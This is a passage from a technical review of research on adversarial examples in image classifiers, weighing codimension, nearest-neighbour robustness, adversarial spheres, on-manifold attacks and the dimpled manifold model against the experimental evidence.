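The missing volume is near the edge of the tube. At distance s from the plane, a ball of radius ε covers only the points above a disc of radius √(ε² − s²) around its training point. These discs are large and overlap close to the plane, but they shrink to single points at the edge, where s = ε. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is near the edge, because the share within a distance s of the plane is (s/ε)^(d−2). At d = 100, only about 0.003% of the volume is within 0.9ε of the plane. There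 is one training point for each area 2ε² of the plane, so the discs cover a share π(ε² − s²)/(2ε²) once they no longer overlap. Averaging this share over the tube gives π/d again.

So the volume share describes a point drawn at random from the tube, which will almost certainly be at the edge. An attacker can stop anywhere, so the share is not the chance that an attack succeeds. At half the maximum distance, the balls cover 96% of the points above the plane, and this figure is the same in 3 dimensions as in 3,072. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use a more relevant quantity, the probability that the label changes somewhere within the attack distance of an input drawn from the data. They prove that the sum of this probability and the classifier's ordinary excess error is within a factor of two of its excess error under attack. However,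 their error rates assume data that fill a whole cube, so they do not measure the effect of codimension.

The share also vanishes because the balls and the tube have the same radius. No finite number of balls centred on the plane can fill a tube of their own radius, since each ball touches the tube's edge only directly above its centre. Even if the centres could be anywhere, covering the tube of radius 1 around a 20-by-20 square would take at least 6,400 balls at d = 100 and 196,000 at d = 3,072, while balls centred on 225 grid points cover the square itself. But if the balls have radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.5, 289 grid points are enough to cover the tube at any d.

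A gap in coverage matters only if the classifier gets the uncovered points wrong. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect adversarial examples to be easy to find if a method behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) explicitly assume that a classifier is "essentially random" far enough from the data manifold, and argue that this distance may be very small. Their example is logistic regression on data that occupy only a few of the available dimensions, where the remaining parameters are free and so, they argue, random. But some learning methods handle empty directions well. If the unused coordinates are zero in all of the data, logistic regression that starts from zero weights leaves the weights on those coordinates at exactly zero, as does a support vector machine.

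### Nearest neighbours and the sampling theorem

The nearest neighbour classifier is one of them. Suppose that every point of the data manifold is within a distance δ of a training point of its own class. Take any point q in the tube, and let p be a point on its class's manifold at most ε away. A straight line from p to another class has to cross the decision axis, which is at least R from both ends. The other class is therefore at least 2R from p, and at least 2R − ε from q. Meanwhile, some training point of the right class is within δ of p, and so within ε + δ of q. The nearest neighbour has the right label whenever

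ε + δ < 2R − ε, or δ < 2(R − ε)

For comparison, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as an algorithm that is correct within a distance R of every training point and may give any answer elsewhere. Then q is safe only if some training point is within R of it, which the cover guarantees when δ ≤ R − ε. By these conditions, adversarial training needs samples twice as closely spaced.

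Both conditions are sufficient, but not always necessary. To prove a real gap, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two parallel k-dimensional planes that are 2 apart, so R = 1. A point at height ε above one plane is at most √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest training point on that plane, and 2 − ε from the other plane. The exact requirements are

nearest neighbours: √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε, or δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

balls of radius 1: √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, or δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

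The spacing δ allowed for nearest neighbours is larger by a factor of 2/√(1 + ε), which is at least √2. The number of samples needed to cover a k-dimensional region is proportional to 1/δ^k, so the balls need at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples, up to a constant factor. This minimum is 2 for ordinary planes (k = 2) and about 1,000 for k = 20. When ε is small, the factor for k = 20 is close to a million.

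This gap grows exponentially with k, the intrinsic dimension of the data, and does not depend on d. Adding empty dimensions changes neither requirement, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present the gap as a weakness of adversarial training in high codimension.

As with support vector machines, high codimension alone does not harm nearest neighbour classifiers. If all the training points are zero in some set of coordinates, moving an input a distance s along those coordinates adds s² to its squared Euclidean distance from every training point, so the order of the distances and the label stay the same. This is equivalent to setting λ to zero in the linear example's extra term λ(n·x − b) for every such direction, without any training. Each training point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point, extends without limit in these empty directions. When the manifold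 is curved, the cells of a dense sample are still elongated in the normal directions.

The theorem requires well-separated classes and dense samples. It tolerates some noise in the inputs, but if the training points are up to τ off the manifold, the allowed spacing falls to 2(R − ε) − τ. Noise in the labels is much worse. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved that if a classifier consults a fixed number of neighbours, the distance to its decision boundary shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever the correct label is uncertain. This happens because such regions fill up with training points of both labels. The paper proposes deleting training points that are too close to confidently labelled points of the other class, then using the nearest neighbour as before.

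Dense sampling is a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and if a class has 20 dimensions, a grid with that many points has about 1.5 points along each direction. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem in which d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 and determine the label by an arbitrary rule, while the last coordinate repeats the label as a tiny positive or negative number. A classifier that uses the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier would have to learn the rule itself. If the training set includes at most 1 in 64 of the possible ±1 combinations, no learning method gets even 51% right under attack on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Prach and Lampert also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers become robust with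 enough data, but without a low-dimensional manifold, their guarantee requires a number of samples exponential in d.

### Experiments with circles and planes

The circle experiments used two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in the plane of the first two coordinates, with all other coordinates set to zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 1,000 random points from each circle and tested it on 1,000 points from each. They averaged the results over 20 retrainings. They attacked the network with perturbations limited in L2 norm, using either a single step along the gradient or 30 smaller steps.

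The network's robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, under both attacks and with two different optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights). The nearest neighbour classifier labelled the same perturbed points almost perfectly at every codimension. Those points were chosen to fool the network, so this result alone is weak evidence that the nearest neighbour classifier is robust, but the sampling theorem supports it. Neighbouring training points on the outer circle are about 0.02 apart on average, which is dense enough to guarantee robustness for ε up to roughly 0.96.

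The network was large enough for the task. To resist perturbations of length 0.9, a boundary made of straight segments has to fit between circles of radius 1.9 and 2.1. This takes only eight segments, which a network of this size can produce. The network also had enough data about the circles. The experiment was meant to isolate errors off the manifold, unlike earlier work on concentric spheres, which had sparse samples and a codimension of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also plotted slices of the boundary for circles in three dimensions, and each training method had extended it off the plane of the data, where there were no labels. Haldar, Xing and Song later proved, in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), that for two-layer networks the gap between d and k makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable off the manifold.

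Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training on two parallel 20-by-20 squares, 2 apart. The training points formed the grid described above, with 225 on each square, and the training attack had a limit of ε = 1. After training, the 30-step attack still easily found adversarial examples within that limit, and the perturbations required became smaller as the codimension rose. A nearest neighbour classifier made no errors on this data at any codimension.

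At first sight, this confirms the coverage argument. The test points are in the worst places for a classifier that is reliable only inside the balls. They are at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, so the slightest move in a normal direction takes them outside every ball.

But the experiments with denser grids suggest another cause. With 1,682 training points instead of 450, each test point is 0.5 from its nearest training point, and with 6,498 it is 0.25. Balls of radius 1 around the training points then cover everything within about 0.87 of the test points on the first grid and 0.97 on the second, whatever the codimension. A network that was correct throughout the balls would be robust up to those distances. The extra samples improved robustness a good deal at low codimension but only slightly at high codimension. The networks were therefore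 probably making mistakes inside the balls, where adversarial training should have made them correct.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a way this could happen in a two-dimensional version of the problem. The trained network's loss was almost flat near the data, and just off the data its gradient curved toward the tangent direction. As a result, the projected gradient descent attack used in training wasted part of its allowed perturbation moving along the data manifold. The network was less robust to attacks that used only the gradient's direction and not its magnitude, so part of its apparent robustness came from gradients that misdirected the training attack.

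### Which way the perturbations point

If missing information about normal directions causes adversarial examples, the perturbations should point in normal directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space (the set of all normal directions) for the single-step attack on circles with ε = 1. The table's middle column gives the share of perturbations within 10° of the normal space, and the last column gives the share expected if the directions were random.

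| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 1 and 10, the adversarial perturbations clearly tend toward normal directions. At codimension 100 the tendency is slight, and at 500 the perturbations are close to normal less often than random noise is. A circle has only one tangent direction, so when there are 500 normal ones, almost any vector is nearly normal.

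Even a perfect classifier would show the strong preference for normal directions seen at low codimension, so this preference is not evidence of a flawed boundary. The shortest path from the inner circle to the outer one runs along a radius, which is perpendicular to the circle. A perfect classifier, with its boundary at radius 2, would therefore give perturbations at exactly 0° to the normal space. At codimension 1, the radial direction is the only normal direction. Telling a good boundary from a bad one would require splitting the normal part of each perturbation into its radial component, which leads to the other class, and its components in the empty dimensions, which do not. Only the components in the empty dimensions exploit the freedom that the labels leave in where the boundary lies.

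### Handwritten digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST with an ordinary convolutional network and an adversarially trained one, under L∞ attacks. The nearest-neighbour classifier did far better than the ordinary network on digits perturbed to fool that network. On digits perturbed to fool the adversarially trained network, it did about as well as that network up to ε = 0.3, the limit used in the network's training, and much better beyond that. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier had 78% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 0%.

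The comparison favours nearest neighbours, because the attacks were aimed at the networks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also wrote an attack for nearest neighbours, which repeatedly finds the closest training images and moves the digit away from those of its own class and towards the others. This attack fooled the nearest neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network. But the perturbed digits had begun to look like the class they were moving towards. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, most people would read one perturbed 0 as an 8, while the network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. They take this as evidence that the nearest neighbour classifier's boundary between digits is closer to the human one. Four example digits are not much evidence, but one would expect this kind of change when an attacker has to cross from one class to another.

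A better attack could still have found smaller perturbations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, settled this by computing the smallest possible perturbation exactly. For a digit z to take its label from a training image x_j of another class, z + δ must be at least as close to x_j as to every training image x_i of the right class. When one writes out the squared distances, the terms in ‖δ‖² cancel:

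δ·(x_j − x_i) + (‖z − x_i‖² − ‖z − x_j‖²)/2 ≥ 0

These conditions are linear in δ, so a computer can find in a reasonable time the shortest δ that satisfies them all, which is not generally possible for neural networks. Earlier attacks on nearest neighbours were far from optimal, but even under this exact attack, nearest neighbours had a lower error than a convolutional network on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

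The shortest adversarial perturbation for a nearest neighbour classifier is always a weighted sum of the differences x_j − x_i between training images. It therefore has no component along directions in which the training images do not vary, however many such directions there are. For example, it can't change a pixel that is black in every training image.

### Training on Voronoi cells

None of this makes nearest neighbours a practical image classifier. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, they get well under half of the test images right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, tried to combine their geometry with a network's accuracy by changing the region that the attacker may search during training:

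min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the Voronoi cell of x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The Voronoi cell of each training image replaces the ball around it. Unlike balls of a fixed size, the cells leave no gaps, and cells of different classes never overlap. Cells are narrower where another class is closer, so there is no ε to choose. The attack climbs the gradient and stops once the image is closer to some training image of another class than to its starting point. To save time, it checks only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes.

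This amounts to training the network to imitate nearest neighbours. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) proves that the nearest neighbour classifier is perfectly robust on the training data against an attacker who must stay inside the cells, and that any other classifier with this property can differ from it only on the cells' edges. Nearest neighbour classification in pixel space is often wrong on CIFAR-10, so a network that fully met the training objective there would make the same mistakes.

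The results fit that concern. On MNIST, the Voronoi network matched the standard adversarially trained network up to ε = 0.3, and at 0.4 its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 2.6% for the standard network. But the standard network was trained only up to 0.3, so one trained at 0.4 is a fairer comparison. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell scored each network by its average accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes. The Voronoi network scored 0.81, the standard network trained at 0.4 scored 0.76, and the one trained at 0.3 scored 0.67. On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi and standard networks both scored 0.29, but the Voronoi network did better on large perturbations and worse on clean images. All of these scores come from the same two gradient attacks as before. Stronger attacks might well lower them, since one of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own networks had learned to mislead a gradient attack.

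The most informative comparison is on the two squares. As the codimension rose from 10 to 500, Voronoi training fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and standard adversarial training fell from 0.94 to 0.87, a loss of 0.07 for each. If higher codimension lowered scores by leaving more of the tube outside the balls, Voronoi training, which doesn't use balls, should have lost much less. These are averages from one small problem, but they suggest that the loss comes mostly from how the network itself behaves in the empty dimensions.

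## Spheres and synthetic letters with known manifolds

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, in a problem with only one normal direction at each point. This suggests that codimension does not explain all adversarial examples. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

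### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. A point can move along its sphere in 499 independent directions, so k = 499 and the codimension is 1. The true class of any data point is known from its distance to the centre, and one can draw as many points as needed.

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 50 million different points. It then made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors using a modified form of projected gradient descent. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, which kept it on its own sphere and in its own class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18, whereas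 the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors everywhere nearby. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z's are the input's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. Where axis i meets the inner sphere, the left-hand side equals αᵢ, so there are errors on the inner sphere if any coefficient is above 1, and on the outer sphere if any is below 1/1.3², or about 0.59. But a random point has a small component along every axis, so its predicted label depends on roughly the average of all 500 coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. With 50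 million points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

According to the codimension argument, labels don't constrain a classifier's slopes in the normal directions. Here, a million labels left the slopes nearly as unconstrained in the tangent directions, because there were so many tangent directions. Training didn't reliably remove the errors either. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect boundary, it had errors on the spheres again within 1,000 further steps, because training lowers the average loss rather than the worst-case loss.

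### Error rate and distance to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this problem, errors have to be close to most points, whatever the classifier. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

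The proof uses the known geometric result that, of all regions covering a given share of a sphere, a single round cap is furthest from the other points on average. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.045 for d = 500. A cap covering 1% of the sphere therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.104. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.10. Any other arrangement of the errors would be closer on average. On a sphere in three dimensions, the average distance to a 1% cap is about 1.2.

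Reducing the error rate increases this distance very slowly. The error rate would have to fall from 1% to less than 2 in a million to raise the distance from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues checked the bound on 60 networks, using five training-set sizes and three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error on the sphere was close to the maximum that the theorem allows for that rate.

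The theorem depends on a large intrinsic dimension, not on codimension. The estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 classes is k = 20. On a unit sphere of that dimension, a 1% error rate would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.5, roughly a third of the typical distance between two random points. In the experiments, the attack found no errors when d was below 100, although some may have existed.

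Real images also vary more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. Most of the variation in MNIST is along about 100 directions. Gilmer and colleagues made a flat cut across the direction of greatest variance, with 1% of the digits beyond it, and the average distance from a digit to the region beyond the cut was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so on MNIST the error rate alone doesn't force errors to be this close. A second cut, across a low-variance direction, had only 0.01% of the digits beyond it but was 0.084 from the average digit. This is the same combination of high accuracy and a nearby boundary that Tanay and Griffin produced by tilting.

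### Were there enough samples?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the spheres were under-sampled, and that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier labels the whole manifold correctly. They had sampled their circles densely to show this.

They are right about the sampling, but no realistic training set would have been dense enough. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so even with no perturbation, the nearest neighbour guarantee described earlier requires a training point within 0.3 of every point on each sphere, which would take more than 10²⁶⁰ points. With 50 million, nearest neighbours would give almost every point on the outer sphere the inner label, because two random outer points are about 1.84 apart, while a random inner point is only about 1.64 from an outer one. The network with squared units needed only 50 million points because the shape of its boundary suited the problem.

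The reply therefore explains where the errors on the spheres come from but does not show that codimension is necessary. The spheres have sparse samples and almost no codimension, while the circles have dense samples and a codimension of up to 500. CIFAR-10 probably combines sparse samples with a high codimension.

A better argument for the codimension side is that the errors on the spheres are not especially close. Even the best possible classifier, with its boundary halfway between the two spheres, is vulnerable to a perturbation of 0.15 if the attacker may leave the sphere. The average distance to an error on the sphere is larger, at 0.18.

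### Letters with known parameters

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied data that is more like real images, with a low intrinsic dimension and a high codimension. They built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter by random amounts. Every image is 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so k = 6 and the codimension is 778. Because a known, differentiable program draws the letters, an attacker can follow the gradient through it and change the six numbers instead of the pixels.

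For real images, they had to learn the manifold. They used EMNIST (a larger set of handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces, labelled male or female). For each class they trained a generator that turns ten numbers into an image, and an encoder that does the reverse. An on-manifold attack encodes an image, changes each of the ten numbers by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and generates a new image from the result. The separate generators are meant to keep the true label from changing.

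The first of their four claims from these experiments is that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. To measure how far, they searched the images that the FONTS program could draw with the same letter and typeface for the one closest to each adversarial example. On EMNIST, they roughly approximated the manifold with the flat subspace through the original image and 50 of its nearest neighbours. They tested 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST, made with an L∞ limit of 0.3. On FONTS, the closest image was almost always the original one, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. The EMNIST result was similar.

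These perturbations are almost perpendicular to the manifold, but random noise is too, because only 6 of the 784 dimensions are tangent to the manifold. The measurement confirms that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that they are closer to perpendicular than noise is.

Stutz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect perturbations normal to the manifold. If training has made the expected loss constant along the manifold near an image, moving in a tangent direction doesn't change the loss, so the gradient must be normal to the manifold. This argument establishes the gradient's direction but not its length, so it applies equally to a classifier that would be hard to attack because its loss rises very slowly off the manifold.

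Their second claim is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. They found them on all four datasets, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and usually larger in pixel terms. The learned manifolds were imperfect, especially for faces, where most generated examples did not look very realistic.

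### Why on-manifold examples are generalisation errors

The third claim is that robustness on the manifold is the same as generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. Stutz and colleagues count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if its original label is still the most likely one, so it is an image the data could have included. If the classifier's score varies continuously, a misclassified image is generally surrounded on the manifold by a small region of other misclassified images. The probability that a new test image lands in that region is part of the true test error. That probability can be far too small to measure, as on the spheres, where a test of 20 million points included no errors.

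A misclassified region off the manifold has zero probability under the data distribution, however large it is, so it adds nothing to the test error. For real images, the distinction between on and off the manifold is less sharp, because camera noise and compression give the manifold some thickness.

To test the link, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As the test error fell, so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real errors. Adversarial training with on-manifold examples also lowered the test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and absent on Fashion-MNIST, but training on attacks that only shifted, sheared, scaled or rotated the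 real images restored it on Fashion-MNIST.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) found a similar link in linear models when the attacker may not change the true label. The error under attack approaches the ordinary test error as the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero.

The fourth claim is that robustness to ordinary attacks does not depend on generalisation. More training data lowered the test error, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. With adversarial training, however, more data improved both accuracy and robustness. On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters.

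This is compatible with the result for the spheres, where fewer errors meant more robustness, because Gilmer and colleagues measured distances along the spheres. Their result is about on-manifold robustness and agrees with the third claim. FONTS has 778 normal directions, and the test error does not measure what the classifier does in any of them. The fourth claim is the best evidence here for the codimension argument, although the comparison varies only the amount of data. Stutz and colleagues found that different training methods gave different combinations of accuracy and robustness.

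### Splitting the risk into two parts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, asked whether one can measure the two kinds of vulnerability separately and add them up. Adversarial risk at size ε is the share of inputs for which some perturbation of length up to ε produces a wrong answer. The normal risk allows only perturbations normal to the manifold at the input, and the in-manifold risk allows only other points on the manifold. For ε small enough that each point in the tube has a unique nearest point on the manifold, they proved that

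R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε)

R_std is the ordinary error rate. NNR, the nearby-normal risk, covers inputs that are safe in both separate senses but within 2ε of a manifold point that is vulnerable to a normal perturbation.

To see where the extra term comes from, take an adversarial example x′ within ε of an input x, and let p be the manifold point nearest to x′. Then p is at most ε from x′ and at most 2ε from x. If the classifier misclassifies p, x is vulnerable to an in-manifold attack. If it classifies p correctly, the step from p to x′ is a successful normal attack on p, though there may be no such attack on x.

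The extra term can account for all of the risk. In the paper's example, the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane and all have the same label. The decision boundary is at a height of 1 above most of the segment, but it dips to ε/2 above n narrow intervals. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the dips cover 1% of the segment, so the normal risk is 1%, and the standard and in-manifold risks are zero. But every point is within 0.005 of a dip, so an attacker can reach the boundary from any point by moving slightly sideways and then up by 0.05, which makes the adversarial risk 100%.

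Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract, that adversarial risk can be nonzero when both the normal and in-manifold risks are zero. The theorem rules this out for a classifier with no ordinary errors, because if the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears and the adversarial risk is at most R_std + R_in(2ε). In the example, the normal risk only approaches zero as n grows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against normal perturbations alone might be enough to make a classifier robust, but this would require removing nearly all of the normal risk.

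Their experiments used circles and flat squares with one normal direction, so they don't test high codimension. The way they counted in-manifold risk is also a problem. In one experiment, the two classes are the two halves of a unit circle, which touch at two points. At ε = 0.1, a network trained on normal perturbations had an adversarial risk of 7.1% and an in-manifold risk, at 2ε, of 13.3%. A perfect classifier would have about 6.4% and 12.7%, because that share of the circle is within reach of the other class. Stutz and colleagues would not count perturbations that cross into the other class as adversarial examples, because the true label changes.

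### High-variance and low-variance attacks

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of image networks' vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. They first used generators, much as Stutz and colleagues had. The table gives accuracy under an ordinary pixel attack and under an attack through the generator.

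| Dataset and training | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but for ordinary networks this holds only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The gap is much larger for adversarially trained networks, but those networks were trained only against small pixel changes, and the generator attack has no limit on how much the pixels change. The comparison shows that resisting small pixel changes doesn't protect a network against large, natural-looking ones.

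Their other experiment makes a fairer comparison because both attacks have the same L2 limit. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ordered the directions in pixel space by how much the training images vary along them, and confined the attacker to either the 500 with the most variance or the 500 with the least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 12% under the high-variance attack and 22% under the low-variance one. It fell to about 5% when the attacker could use all 3,072 directions.

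If the network's gradients pointed in random directions, the two attacks would be equally strong. The high-variance attack was stronger, so the gradients must point more along directions in which images differ, as expected if the network uses those differences to classify. However, calling this attack "on-manifold" is doubtful, because 500 directions are far more than the estimated 20 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 class, and a straight line along a high-variance direction can immediately leave a curved manifold.

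They report that adversarially trained networks are also more vulnerable to the high-variance attack, but the accuracies given in the text show the opposite, with 58.74% under the low-variance attack with 1,000 directions and 66.43% under the high-variance one. Both are below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack, which can't be right if the limits were the same, since an unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation that a restricted one can.

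Xiao and colleagues also analysed a model in which each class has a normal distribution. Regular attacks in this model concentrate on directions with little or no variance, and adversarial training increases the variance it assigns to those directions. Training against the generator attack mainly increases the variance of the directions that already have the most. They observed the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it may explain why neither kind of training protects well against the other kind of attack. Training against both at once gave about 96% accuracy under each attack on MNIST, but only 50% and 29% on CIFAR-10.

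### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate far more realistic images than the generators of 2018, so they approximate the manifold better. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used one to produce "natural adversarial samples", which they define as ordinary test errors, meaning unaltered natural images that a classifier gets wrong. One example is a shark lying on sand, which a classifier may mislabel if it has learned to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them.

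Using the classifier's gradient to steer the diffusion model towards a wrong label mostly failed to produce natural errors, even though the diffusion model keeps the image realistic. The images generated with and without steering differed only by the kind of faint perturbation that an ordinary attack adds. Collins and colleagues suggest that the process settles on these perturbations because they are very close to natural images. If so, off-manifold errors are easier to reach than on-manifold ones even when the diffusion model favours images on the manifold.

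To avoid them, they averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens faint perturbations, and steered towards images with features of both classes. The resulting images fooled other classifiers much more often than those from earlier methods, and were statistically more like known test errors. This supports the view that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, and suggests that different networks share these errors because the networks learn the same misleading cues.

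*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) supports the related claim that training on such examples improves generalisation. It describes a detector of AI-generated images trained on adversarial images, which are made by altering the random noise a diffusion model starts from. This training raised the detector's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 79.19% to 94.63%, while training on pixel attacks gave much smaller gains.

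### How much codimension can explain

Codimension cannot explain why adversarial examples exist, since they occur even on spheres with a single normal direction. It also cannot explain the test errors that an attacker finds by staying on the manifold, which come from learning a high-dimensional or complicated manifold from too few samples. Better generalisation reduces these errors.

It may explain why such small perturbations are enough. Attacks on FONTS left the manifold, and they succeeded about as often however well the network generalised. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples confined to off-manifold directions are much closer to the original image than on-manifold ones, and only slightly further away than unrestricted ones. Off-manifold directions therefore probably account for most of the vulnerability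 of ordinary image networks to small perturbations.

This cannot be expressed as a percentage. With 500 directions of each kind, 88% of the test images were misclassified under the high-variance attack and 78% under the low-variance one, so at least 66% were misclassified under both. Removing either weakness would leave most of those images open to the other attack. The nearby-normal risk makes a percentage even harder to assign, because some inputs are vulnerable only to a combination of the two.

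Even the off-manifold share is only partly due to codimension, because the size of the slopes in the normal directions also depends on how the networks were built and trained.

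## Image classifiers and the dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021, revised 2022), Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed a reason why training would give image networks steep slopes in the normal directions. They argue that training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold, then bends it slightly so that each example falls on the correct side. If so, the boundary lies very close to every natural image, just off the manifold.

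### A sheet in a cube

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" illustrates its model with a flat sheet halfway up a cube, at height z = 0.5. The sheet is the data manifold, so k = 2 and d = 3, and red and blue clusters of training examples alternate across it in a chessboard pattern. The trained network's boundary was almost parallel to the sheet, passing just below it at each red cluster and just above it at each blue one, rather than separating the clusters with vertical walls through the sheet, as one might expect. The shallow bends in this boundary are the model's dimples.

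An attacker only has to push a red example down through the boundary to change its label, and the distance is much shorter than the distance across the sheet to a blue cluster. If red means cat and blue means guacamole, the network labels a huge region under the sheet as guacamole, although nothing in it looks like guacamole.

The tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's account is flat and crosses the data once, at a shallow angle, so examples further from the crossing are also further from the boundary. A dimpled boundary crosses the sheet between every pair of neighbouring red and blue clusters and stays close to the sheet everywhere. Shamir and colleagues point out that the two boundaries look alike near any single crossing.

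To explain why training produces this shape, they start from a random boundary. Where the boundary lies well above the sheet, the blue examples are already on the correct side, so training only pushes it down, at the red clusters. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up at the blue clusters. Most pushes therefore move the boundary towards the sheet.

One normal direction is not enough for ten classes, because a sheet has only two sides. Shamir and colleagues suggest that each pair of classes has its own boundary, and that the normal directions leading to different boundaries are roughly perpendicular. This requires several normal directions, and image data has many.

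### Steep slopes and shallow dimples

The connection between dimples and slopes is easiest to see with the extra term from the lending example. Let the score at a point of the cube be

g(x, y) + λ(z − 0.5)

with positive scores meaning red. On the sheet, the score is just g. The boundary is where the score is zero, at a height of

z = 0.5 − g(x, y)/λ

If the examples have scores of +2 and −2, the boundary is 0.1 away from them when λ = 20 and 0.01 away when λ = 200. Shamir and colleagues argue that a large λ makes training easier, because the boundary then needs only gentle bends to pass below a red cluster and above the blue one next to it. They add that robust networks tend to be less accurate because they must limit the slopes, which makes training harder.

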